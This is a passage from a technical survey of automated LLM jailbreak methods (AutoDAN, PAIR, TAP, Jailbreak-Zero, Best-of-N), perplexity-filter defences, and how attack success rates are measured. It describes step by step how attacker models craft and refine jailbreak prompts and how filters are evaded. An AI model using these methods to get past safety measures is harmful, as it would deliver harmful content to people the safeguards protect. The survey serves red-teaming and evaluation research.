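Recent tests suggest that the search can still turn a hand-written prompt that no longer works into one that does. Collu and colleagues ran AutoDAN on 100 goals against three newer open models. The unmodified prompt succeeded on 34% of goals on Llama-3.2-3B, 4% on Qwen3Guard-4B and none on Qwen-3.6-27B, a 2026 model. After the search, the rates were 100%, 87% and 89%. These successes are probably real, because a person who checked 100 replies from the experiments agreed with the judge on 98.

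On the two smaller models, it hardly mattered which prompts the algorithm selected. Collu and colleagues had built a faster variant in which a small classifier uses the model's internal activations to estimate how likely the model is to refuse. When they reversed the selection to keep the prompts the classifier rated likely to be refused, the attack still succeeded on 89% to 99% of goals. A judge checked the top prompts in every generation, and the search stopped at the first success. With up to 80 generations, that amounts to many attempts with slightly different wording, which may be enough on a weak model. Hofer and colleagues found something similar with their random version of GCG.

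Selection mattered more on the 27-billion-parameter model. A classifier that read only the first layer, which had little useful signal, gave success rates of 28% to 32%. One that read the tenth layer gave 79% to 82%, close to the 89% with AutoDAN's usual fitness score.

A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, can make a far larger difference than any of these refinements. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2 without one and acknowledge that their attack does poorly against robust system prompts. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ran HarmBench's version of AutoDAN on ten open models, all with Llama-2's safety-focused system prompt. On Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 1% of goals, compared with the 60.8% Liu and colleagues had reported, while GCG still succeeded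 on 36%.

AutoDAN averaged 22% across all ten models. It reached 61% to 69% on Gemma-2-2B, Starling-7B and Vicuna-13B, but no more than 5% on any of the six Llama models. Collu and colleagues later got 100% on one of those six, Llama-3.2-3B. The system prompt may explain much of that gap, and the repeated checking by a judge probably explains some of the rest. A claim that a model "resists AutoDAN" means little unless it specifies the system prompt and the stopping rule.

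### Perplexity, and why a filter on it misses these prompts

Readability matters because one of the simplest defences against GCG is to reject text that doesn't look like language. The usual measure is perplexity, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines for a text of n tokens as

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁))

The probabilities come from a language model, and a lower perplexity means more predictable text. Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25. The perplexity is about 4.5, as if each token had been one of four or five equally likely options. If the third token had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would be about 25, and if all four did, it would be 10,000. GCG's suffixes resemble the last case, since the search picks tokens for their effect on the target model, whether or not they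 belong together.

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that all of those requests would pass. They tested the filter on GCG suffixes with five models, and at most 1% got through. A second version checked the text in windows of ten tokens, so that a long normal passage couldn't hide a short strange one, and it caught all the suffixes.

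Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to their own attack and to GCG:

| Target model | GCG, no filter | GCG, with filter | AutoDAN, no filter | AutoDAN, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97.1% | 39.2% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Guanaco-7B | 98.1% | 40.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.4% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

The filter had no effect on AutoDAN. Its prompts had an average perplexity of 39 to 54, compared with 459 to 1,532 for GCG's. GCG still succeeded around 40% of the time on the two easier models, which is a little surprising given what Jain and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues stopped each GCG search as soon as the model complied, so some of the suffixes may still have contained many of the repeated exclamation marks they started with, which are easy to predict.

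Rewording the prompt before it reaches the model works better than filtering, but not well enough. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase prompts sent to Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 6%, because the paraphrase usually dropped the gibberish. AutoDAN's fell only to 68%, because its prompts rely on their meaning, which a paraphrase keeps.

Perplexity filters also block harmless prompts. The two versions that Jain and colleagues tested blocked an average of 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions. A single typo can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), adding a "d" to the end of "This film is good" raises its perplexity under GPT-2 from 137 to 1,045. Jain and colleagues think that blocking one in ten legitimate requests would be untenable and suggest using perplexity to decide which prompts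 need further checks.

A perplexity filter doesn't reliably stop GCG either, once the attacker knows about it. Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG's loss and found that the search couldn't keep perplexity low and still produce successful attacks. At the strongest setting where the attack still worked at all, only 20% of suffixes passed the windowed filter. Boreiko and colleagues instead restricted GCG to replacement tokens that kept the text below the filter's threshold. Its average success rate over their ten models fell only from 28% to 24%, still above AutoDAN's 19% under the same filter.

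Their filter was more lenient, however. It measured how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is in a trillion tokens of text, and they set the threshold to let 99.9% of natural text through. The two experiments are compatible because a strict filter can hold back an adapted GCG but annoys many users, while a filter that users would tolerate barely hinders the attacker. AutoDAN has a real advantage over GCG against a fixed filter, but the advantage is much smaller when the attacker adapts GCG to that filter.

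### The gradient-based AutoDAN

Zhu and colleagues wanted to generate readable prompts without a hand-written starting point. Their method adds tokens to the end of the request from left to right, as a language model does when it writes. It chooses each token both to make the affirmative opening more probable, as in GCG, and to continue the text naturally.

For each position the algorithm first makes a shortlist of 512 tokens. It ranks the whole vocabulary by adding the gradient of the jailbreak objective, multiplied by a weight w₁, to the log-probability of each token as the next word. Without the second term the shortlist would contain almost nothing readable. It then tries every token on the list and computes an exact score:

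score(x) = w₂ × log p(t₁…tₘ | q, a, x) + log p(x | q, a)

where a is the part of the suffix already written. It samples a token according to these scores and repeats the process at the same position until the top candidate recurs, then moves on to the next position.

The published weights are w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 100. With w₂ at 100, a token 3,000 times less natural than its rival can still be chosen if it makes the opening about 8% more probable. Much of the text's readability must therefore come from the shortlist. The jailbreak objective determines the choice where many words could come next, but where grammar allows only one, that word is usually chosen.

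On Vicuna, suffixes that Zhu and colleagues built on 25 goals succeeded on 88% of new goals, compared with 96% for GCG. The team then added a perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 10% of real users' prompts. GCG's success rate fell to zero, while the team's own attack stayed at 88%. Its suffixes had a perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary prompts was 126, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block most ordinary prompts. GCG's suffixes averaged 287,884, far above the figures Liu and colleagues reported. The two teams measured perplexity with different models, and Zhu and colleagues scored the suffix alone, so a threshold from one set-up can't be reused in another.

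Although the algorithm had no example jailbreaks to copy, some of its suffixes used the same tricks as hand-written jailbreaks, such as moving the request into a fictional setting or another language, or adding many formatting instructions. Zhu and colleagues connect these tricks to the two mechanisms that Wei and colleagues proposed, mismatched generalization and competing objectives. The overlap with hand-written jailbreaks is good evidence that these weaknesses are in the models and aren't just a product of what people thought to try.

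The method worked less well on Llama-2. At the usual weights, suffixes built for one goal succeeded on 11% of others. Raising w₂ to 150 increased this to 35%, but also raised the perplexity to 769. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that genetic attacks do better on this model and stay readable, but need hand-written prompts to start from.

Transfer results also differ between the two AutoDANs. Suffixes that the non-genetic version made on Vicuna got past GPT-4's refusals 29% of the time, although people who labelled a separate sample of 200 GPT-4 replies counted only 10.5% as successes. The genetic version succeeded on GPT-4 less than 1% of the time. The teams used different source models and versions of GPT-4, so the results don't show that one method transfers better, but a reader who confused the two papers could misjudge the risk.

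### AutoDAN-Turbo

Two of the researchers behind the genetic version later helped develop *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which shares little with it except the name. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a third model scores how harmful the reply is. When one prompt scores higher than another, a fourth model describes what changed, and the system stores that description in a library as a strategy. It indexes each strategy by a numerical representation of the reply to the weaker prompt. When the target model later gives a similar reply, the system retrieves the strategies that produced the largest improvements and passes them to the attacker model. If it finds only strategies that did not help, it instructs the attacker model to avoid them and try something new. The library keeps growing and works across goals and target models. The method succeeded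 on 88.5% of HarmBench goals against a late-2023 version of GPT-4, and on 93.4% after the researchers added seven strategies designed by people. It needs only the target model's replies, so a tester can use it directly on a closed model, which neither of the earlier AutoDANs allows.

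## PAIR: one language model attacking another

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses one language model to write jailbreak prompts for another. The attacker model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt, much as a person would. PAIR needs only the target's replies, not the gradients GCG uses or the token probabilities the genetic AutoDAN uses, so an outsider can run it directly on a closed commercial model. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) took the idea from social engineering, in which an attacker talks a person into breaking a rule.

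### The loop

Before the first round, the tester gives the attacker model long instructions that state the goal, include a few worked examples and prescribe one of three persuasion styles: logical appeal, authority endorsement or role-playing. The instructions also tell the attacker to aim for a reply from the target model that opens by agreeing, which is what GCG optimises for. Each round then has four steps.

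1. The attacker writes a short assessment of the last attempt, followed by a new prompt P.
2. The target model receives P and writes a reply R.
3. The judge reads P and R and returns a score S, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
4. If S is 1, the search stops and returns P. If S is 0, the software adds P, R and S to the attacker's conversation history and the next round begins.

The attacker has its earlier attempts in front of it, but the target doesn't. Each prompt reaches the target as the start of a new conversation, so nothing in its input reveals that someone has been rewording the same request. A run on goal G that fails twice and then succeeds might go like this:

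| Round | Attacker model sees | Target model sees | Target's reply | Judge sees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, including G | P₁ | R₁, a refusal | P₁ and R₁ | 0 |
| 2 | The same, plus P₁, R₁ and the score | P₂ | R₂, a harmless general answer | P₂ and R₂ | 0 |
| 3 | The same, plus P₂, R₂ and the score | P₃ | R₃, a harmful answer | P₃ and R₃ | 1 |

The wording of the first refusal may indicate to the attacker what triggered it. The second reply can show the attacker that the target will now answer, but that the prompt has drifted away from G. PAIR gets more information from each failure than GCG, which gets only a number for each candidate at each step.

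In the original experiments, the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Its input didn't include G either, so an unsafe reply about something slightly different could count as a success.

Chao and colleagues also tested how much the attacker's instructions matter, with Vicuna-13B as the target. The success rate fell from 93% to 76% without the worked examples, and to 87% without the written assessment. The smaller drop may be chance, because the paper also reports 88% for what appears to be the same standard set-up.

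### Breadth and depth

PAIR runs N of these conversations, called streams, in parallel. Each lasts up to K rounds, so PAIR sends at most N × K prompts per goal. The default is 30 streams of 3 rounds, or 90 prompts.

PAIR's success seems to come mostly from starting again many times, rather than from refining prompts over many rounds. Chao and colleagues found that a jailbreak was most likely to appear in the first or second round. Streams of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Running many streams can turn a small chance of success per stream into a high overall success rate. If each stream independently had a 2% chance of success, 30 streams would succeed on 45% of goals (1 − 0.98³⁰). At 3% per stream, they would succeed on 60%.

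Role-playing alone could jailbreak Vicuna on 82 of the 88 goals where PAIR succeeded. Authority endorsement was usually the least effective of the persuasion styles.

### The original results

These figures come from the paper's 2024 revision, which used JailbreakBench's 100 goals and an open-weight attacker model, Mixtral. Developers have long since replaced all the target models.

| Target model | Success rate | Queries per success |
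|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none succeeded |

The last column averages only over the goals where PAIR succeeded. A failed goal uses all 90 queries. Including failed goals, PAIR used about 5,800 queries to find 48 jailbreaks for GPT-4, or 121 per jailbreak, and about 2,200 per jailbreak for Llama-2. Claude Instant's low figure is based on only three successes.

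On the same goals, GCG succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-2, so PAIR did better on both. But on 50 AdvBench goals, with Vicuna as its attacker model, PAIR succeeded 100% of the time on Vicuna and only 10% on Llama-2, where GCG succeeded 54% of the time. GCG's queries were also counted differently in the two experiments (256,000 per success in one and 5,120 in the other), so they may differ in more than their goals.

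A developer can reach opposite conclusions about whether a new version of a model is safer, depending on whether they test it with PAIR or GCG. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. PAIR's success rate on HarmBench fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Each GCG run lasted only ten steps, so the GCG figures are weak evidence of what a full search would find.

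PAIR's prompts transferred better than GCG's suffixes to most models that were vulnerable at all. Chao and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on Vicuna and sent them to the other targets:

| Attack on Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama-2 and both Claudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 52% | 27% | 25% | 0% to 1% |
| GCG | 57% | 4% | 4% | 0% |

They think this is because PAIR's prompts work through their meaning, and models trained on similar text have similar weaknesses to such prompts. AutoDAN's readable prompts showed a similar pattern, including the failure on Llama-2.

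A perplexity filter was also less effective against PAIR than against GCG. On Vicuna, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 88% to 81% and GCG's from 56% to 3%. On GPT-3.5, however, PAIR's rate fell from 51% to 17%, a surprisingly large drop for prompts that read like ordinary text. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to copies of the prompt, was more effective and cut PAIR's rate on Vicuna to 39%. The researchers generated the prompts against undefended models, so PAIR could not adapt them to either defence.

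### Why PAIR is cheap

On average, PAIR needed 34 seconds and less than three cents to jailbreak Vicuna, while GCG needed 1.8 hours on an A100 processor. GCG changes one token per step, but PAIR's attacker can rewrite the whole prompt at once and draw on what it learned in training about how people persuade each other.

The query counts exaggerate the difference, though, because a GCG evaluation takes much less compute than a round of PAIR, in which two models generate text and a third scores it. The memory figures in the PAIR paper (366 MB against GCG's 72 GB) aren't comparable either, because PAIR's models ran on someone else's servers.

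Ehghaghi and colleagues instead counted arithmetic operations. To succeed on half of HarmBench's goals against Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR needed an average of 39 trillion operations per goal and GCG needed 400 trillion, about ten times as many. The original query counts differ by a factor of thousands. Against a model with half a billion parameters, the two attacks needed nearly the same number of operations (15.5 and 20 trillion), because PAIR's attacker has 7 billion parameters regardless of the target's size. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also found that attacks based on prompting tend to need less computation than those based on optimisation.

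For an outsider, computation may matter less than access to the model. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the number of calls to the target, because providers limit how fast users can send requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. A developer testing its own model doesn't face these limits and could send far more than 90 prompts per goal.

### What else the score depends on

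A PAIR result depends on the attacker model as well as the target. In the original paper, with Vicuna as the target, Mixtral as attacker succeeded on 88% of goals, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suggest that safety training hindered GPT-3.5 as an attacker. GPT-3.5 was also harder to keep to the required output format, because the software could write the start of an open model's answer but not a hosted model's.

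He and colleagues ran PAIR on JailbreakBench with two attacker models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and kept everything else the same:

| Target model | Qwen as attacker | Mistral as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 77% |
| Average | 54.4% | 62.6% |

The average moved by eight points, but the differences in individual rows are more concerning. With Qwen as the attacker, the larger Llama looks much safer than the smaller one, but with Mistral they are about equal. The larger GPT-OSS looks slightly less safe than the smaller one in the first column and much safer in the second.

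An attacker model can also refuse to write the prompt. A refusal wastes a round and, unless the tester records it separately, counts as resistance by the target. Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, ran more than 6,000 conversations between attacker and target models. The more often an attacker refused, the less harm it produced, with a rank correlation of −0.93. But safety training doesn't rule a model out as an attacker. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) replaced Mixtral with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini because the OpenAI model found more successful attacks.

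Random sampling affects PAIR's results less than the choice of attacker does. The attacker writes with a good deal of randomness so that the streams differ, which means two runs won't produce the same prompts. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, and their 95% intervals for PAIR's average success rate were at most two percentage points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about three points between single runs. The original paper's two Vicuna results, 88% and 93%, differ by about as much as this variation would lead one to expect.

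The stopping rule and the number of attempts vary between papers. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), the search continues until the judge gives the maximum score of 10, while the original search stops once the judge answers yes. As with AutoDAN, a judge that wrongly passes a reply ends the search too early. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) used one stream of five rounds, or at most 5 prompts per goal, while *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* used 15 streams of three rounds, or at most 45. A study by He and colleagues used a single stream of up to 100 rounds. With Qwen as the attacker, the average success rate was 0.8% after one call, 30% after five, 37% after ten and 54% after a hundred. A single long stream probably understates what a hundred calls could achieve, because the original attacker models got stuck in long conversations.

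Together, these choices can greatly change PAIR's measured success rate. He and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 78.5% of HarmBench's plain requests against GPT-4o. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports 39% for PAIR against the same model on the same benchmark, but with a different judge.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 500 pairings of attacker and target models, with PAIR among the attacks. Success dropped once the target was more capable than the attacker. Nathanson and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. Average harm rose with the logarithm of the attacker's size relative to the target's, with a correlation of 0.51, so relative size accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Harm scores also varied more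 between attackers (a variance of 0.18) than between targets (0.10), which is a concern for anyone who wants an attack score to describe the target. These numbers may not apply to PAIR, because the conversations ran over several turns and the target could see the earlier ones.

More capable attacker models need less help from people. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), reasoning models planned and carried out persuasive conversations after a single set of instructions. Results differed between attackers, and some refused or gave up early. The researchers warn that each new generation of reasoning models could be used to undo the safety training of older models.

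A weak attacker can succeed against a stronger model. Mistral-7B succeeded on 83% of goals against a Llama model ten times its size and on 77% against GPT-4o, but it did much worse against GPT-OSS-20B, which is smaller than that Llama. The target's safety training presumably matters at least as much as its general ability.

This complicates the use of PAIR as a release gate. Keeping the same attacker model lets a developer compare versions, but if each version is more capable than the last, the attacker becomes relatively weaker, and the success rate may fall even if the safety training hasn't improved. If the developer switches to a stronger attacker, the new results can't be compared with the earlier ones unless the new attacker is also run on the old version.

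### Successors

The best-known successor to PAIR is Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tree of Attacks*. In each round, the attacker writes several revisions of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards revisions that have drifted off the goal before they reach the target. It then scores the target's replies and keeps the best prompts for the next round. PAIR is equivalent to TAP without branching or pruning. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of a set of AdvBench goals with an average of 22.5 queries. The success rate fell to 48% without branching and to 72% without pruning, and removing pruning also raised the average number of queries to 55.4.

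TAP's advantage is smaller when both attacks get the same number of calls. On HarmBench, with a limit of 100 calls, He and colleagues measured an average success rate of 70% for TAP and 61% for PAIR, though PAIR did better on GPT-OSS-120B. Best-of-N, which has no attacker model and repeatedly makes random changes to the characters in a request, averaged 81%.

*Jailbreak-Zero*, from researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, takes PAIR's emphasis on breadth much further. For each goal, an attacker model writes 1,000 prompts without refining them. The software tries them on two small open models, takes five replies from each, and sends only the 30 most successful prompts to the real target. This succeeded on 99.5% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 3% for PAIR on the same Claude model.

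Hu and colleagues also object to fixed lists of goals, because a model trained on the list may have memorised what to refuse. They instead give the attacker a written policy, such as a definition of privacy violations, and let it look for any request that makes the target violate the policy. They then train the attacker on its own successes and failures. Training on 2,000 examples for each of nine policies raised its average success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 21% to 56% across all 14 policies. The attacker also improved on the five policies it hadn't trained on, although those gains began to shrink with more than 3,000 examples per policy.

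To simulate a developer's response, they also trained the target over two rounds to refuse the attacks that had worked. An untrained attacker's success rate fell by about a third, from 21.1% to 13.7%. The success rate of an attacker that they retrained against each new version of the target fell by about a fifth, from 48.4% to 39.4%.

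## What an attack success rate estimates

One paper reports a 78.5% success rate for PAIR against GPT-4o, and another reports 39%. Both could be accurate, because "attack success rate" refers to many different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish these quantities using ideas from measurement theory in the social sciences.

They compare an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors care about the trial because it estimates the survival rate among all patients with the disease, most of whom weren't in it. In the same way, an ASR on 100 goals is an estimate of a probability that also covers goals outside the list. Four choices define that probability:

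| Choice | What it settles | What a test uses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal distribution, D | Which harmful requests matter, and how much each one counts | A list such as HarmBench's |
| Success criterion, s | Which replies are really harmful | A judge, J |
| Conditions, C | The attacker's access and budget, and the target's settings | The attack code and its configuration |
| Aggregation rule | How the results of several tries at a goal become one result | The scoring script |

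With one reply per goal, the probability is

a = P[s(R, G) = 1]

where G is a random goal from D and R is the target model's reply under the conditions C. With a best-of-K rule, it is the probability that at least one of K replies meets the criterion.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing. Three-year survival on an old drug, for example, isn't worth comparing with two-year survival on a new one. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR is a sound estimate of its own probability. A confidence interval doesn't establish either condition, because it only accounts for chance variation in the sample.

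A poor list of goals is enough to invalidate a measurement. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use, and reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten political requests against OpenAI's policy. One clearly asked for something the policy forbids, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the ten only asked whether the model could do something. Comparing success rates across categories is also risky, because nobody has checked that requests in different categories are equally hard to get answered.

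### Best of K

Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If p is 0.01, the attacker succeeds 39% of the time with 50 tries and 98% of the time with 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison with GCG on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The other method, generation exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control randomness. It drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 for the judge. Generation exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but for GCG the judge saw only one reply per goal, to the suffix that remained after 500 steps. The researchers concluded that their method, generation exploitation, was more effective.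 Chouldechova and colleagues object that the two numbers estimate different probabilities, and suggest it would be fairer to count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search worked.

Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna with the same judge. One that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64% with up to 25 replies per goal, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, scored 32% with one reply per goal. When both could use up to five, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. The second test also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

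Averages can hide how much repetition will help. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, and drew 49 replies to each request. The one-shot ASR on Llama-2-13B-Chat stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 ASR rose. The chance of success had fallen for many requests, while more requests had moved from almost no chance to a small one. An invented test with two goals has the same pattern:

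| | Goal 1, one try | Goal 2, one try | One-shot ASR | Best-of-49 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 40% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| High temperature | 35% | 5% | 20% | 96% |

The formula therefore has to be applied to each goal separately. Using the average one-shot rate instead, with p = 0.2 and K = 49, gives almost 100%, but the true answer in the first row is 50%.

Repeating a request unchanged can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the earlier comparison to Llama-2-7B-Chat, unchanged, and sampled 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The 83% is also less alarming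 because the earlier study had reported 31% with a single ordinary reply, probably because so many of the requests were harmless. Even so, a best-of-K score for a new attack means little unless the researchers also report the score from K plain repetitions.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent, but many tries in GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are not, because each method builds new prompts on the results of earlier ones. Separate PAIR streams are closer to independent tries.

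Tries can also duplicate each other. If the prompt is fixed and the target always picks the most probable token, 100 tries should give the same reply 100 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct replies per goal and dividing by the number of tries. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments. A much lower ratio would mean that the attacker had fewer real tries than reported.

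### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If a share a of the replies is harmful, the judge correctly flags TPR × a of all replies and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − a). With one reply per goal, the expected score is the sum:

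expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems. Each gives harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. These error rates fit their example:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | True rate | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 50% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% |
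| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 50% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies than on System A's. If neither system ever gave a harmful reply, A would still score 16% and B would score 30%. The safer a model becomes, the larger the share of its ASR that comes from the judge's false positives.

Solving the equation for a gives a correction:

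a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For both systems this gives 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. This calculation requires error rates measured on replies from the same model under the same attack. Researchers rarely report these rates, although Chouldechova and colleagues recommend doing so. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one team whose two judges often misclassified a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that error on other models. They also suspect that gibberish suffixes like GCG's produce more confused replies, which a judge may wrongly count as successes.

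Even if a developer runs the same attack and judge on every version of its model, a change in the style of the replies could alter the judge's error rates without altering how often the model does harm. OpenAI made such a change when it moved from refusals to safe completions.

Best-of-K scoring makes false positives more likely. If every reply to a goal is harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the judge still counts a success with probability 1 − (1 − FPR)ᴷ. At an FPR of 1%, a safe model would have an attack success rate of 39% with 50 replies per goal and 98% with 392. Real errors probably cluster on certain goals, which would make the effect smaller. Checking a judge on single replies is still not enough, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the whole procedure, including the step that selects a reply.

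Their own test of a hundred plain replies per request on Llama-2-7B-Chat illustrates the danger. The language-model judge counted a success for half of the requests, and a search for refusal phrases counted one for all of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or off-topic. That test used a temperature of 0.8. Chouldechova and colleagues measured their 83% at 2.0, which makes strange replies more likely, so that figure may include some false positives too.

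### One attack, many configurations

An attack like PAIR has many possible configurations, and a paper may report only the best of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two extra numbers. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means all configurations do equally well, and a value near 1 means only one or a few work. Union Coverage is the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeds. If, out of four goals, one configuration succeeds on goals 1 and 2 and another on goals 2 and 3, each has an ASR of 50% but their Union Coverage is 75%.

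Maple and colleagues ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench goals with each of its three persuasion styles. Every run was a single stream of one, two or three rounds, which makes nine configurations per target model.

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, three rounds | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal, three rounds | 55% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement, three rounds | 69% | 75% |
| Mean of all nine configurations | 39.7% | 51.6% |
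| VSM | 0.425 | 0.312 |
| Union Coverage | 88% | 93% |

Authority endorsement did best on both models, although it was usually the weakest style in the original PAIR experiments. A tester who ran only that style on Mistral would have missed 19 goals that could be reached with another style.

VSM depends on which configurations go into the average, and six of these nine were runs of only one or two rounds. Among the three-round runs, the VSM on Mistral is (69 − 59) / 69, or 0.14. Union Coverage rises with the number of tries, as a best-of-K score does. Maple and colleagues conclude that the styles complement each other, but using three styles also means three tries at each goal. If the styles succeeded independently and all goals were equally hard, they would together cover 93% of goals on Mistral, slightly more than the 88% observed. Running authority endorsement three times might have covered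 nearly as many goals.

The same paper reports more extreme results for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a cipher and then sends the request in it. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the average configuration succeeded on less than 3% of goals and the best on 17%. For 43% of goals, at least one of the 36 configurations succeeded. Someone who tested a single, poorly chosen configuration would probably have concluded that the attack didn't work.

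### Forecasting more tries at the same goals

Since success grows with the number of tries, researchers have looked for a way to predict the growth from a small test. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced the random-changes attack of the same name and found that its success rate roughly follows a power law in the number of tries N:

−log(ASR) = A × N⁻ᴮ

Here A and B are constants fitted to each combination of attack, target and judge. The fit was good enough to forecast results using only a tenth of the samples, though on some models, including GPT-4o, success seemed to grow faster than the curve predicted.

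Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the pattern by differences between goals. They assume that the goals' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken then shrinks as a power of N. Given the ASR after n tries, their forecast for N tries is

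ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)ᶜ

where c describes how many very resistant goals there are. Suppose 80% of goals have fallen after 100 tries and c is 0.3. With 1,000 tries, the unbroken share shrinks from 20% to 20% × 0.1⁰·³, or about 10%, so the forecast is 90%.

They tested this with three attacks, two target models and two judges on 159 HarmBench goals. Forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each goal's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, was off by 12 points. It predicts that a goal with no successes in 100 tries will never have one, but if the true success rate is 0.5% per try, the attack will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 tries.

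Success rates grow at different speeds for different attacks, so which attack looks stronger can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to characters succeeded less often at first than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but overtook it at 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of goals and ADV-LLM on 75%.

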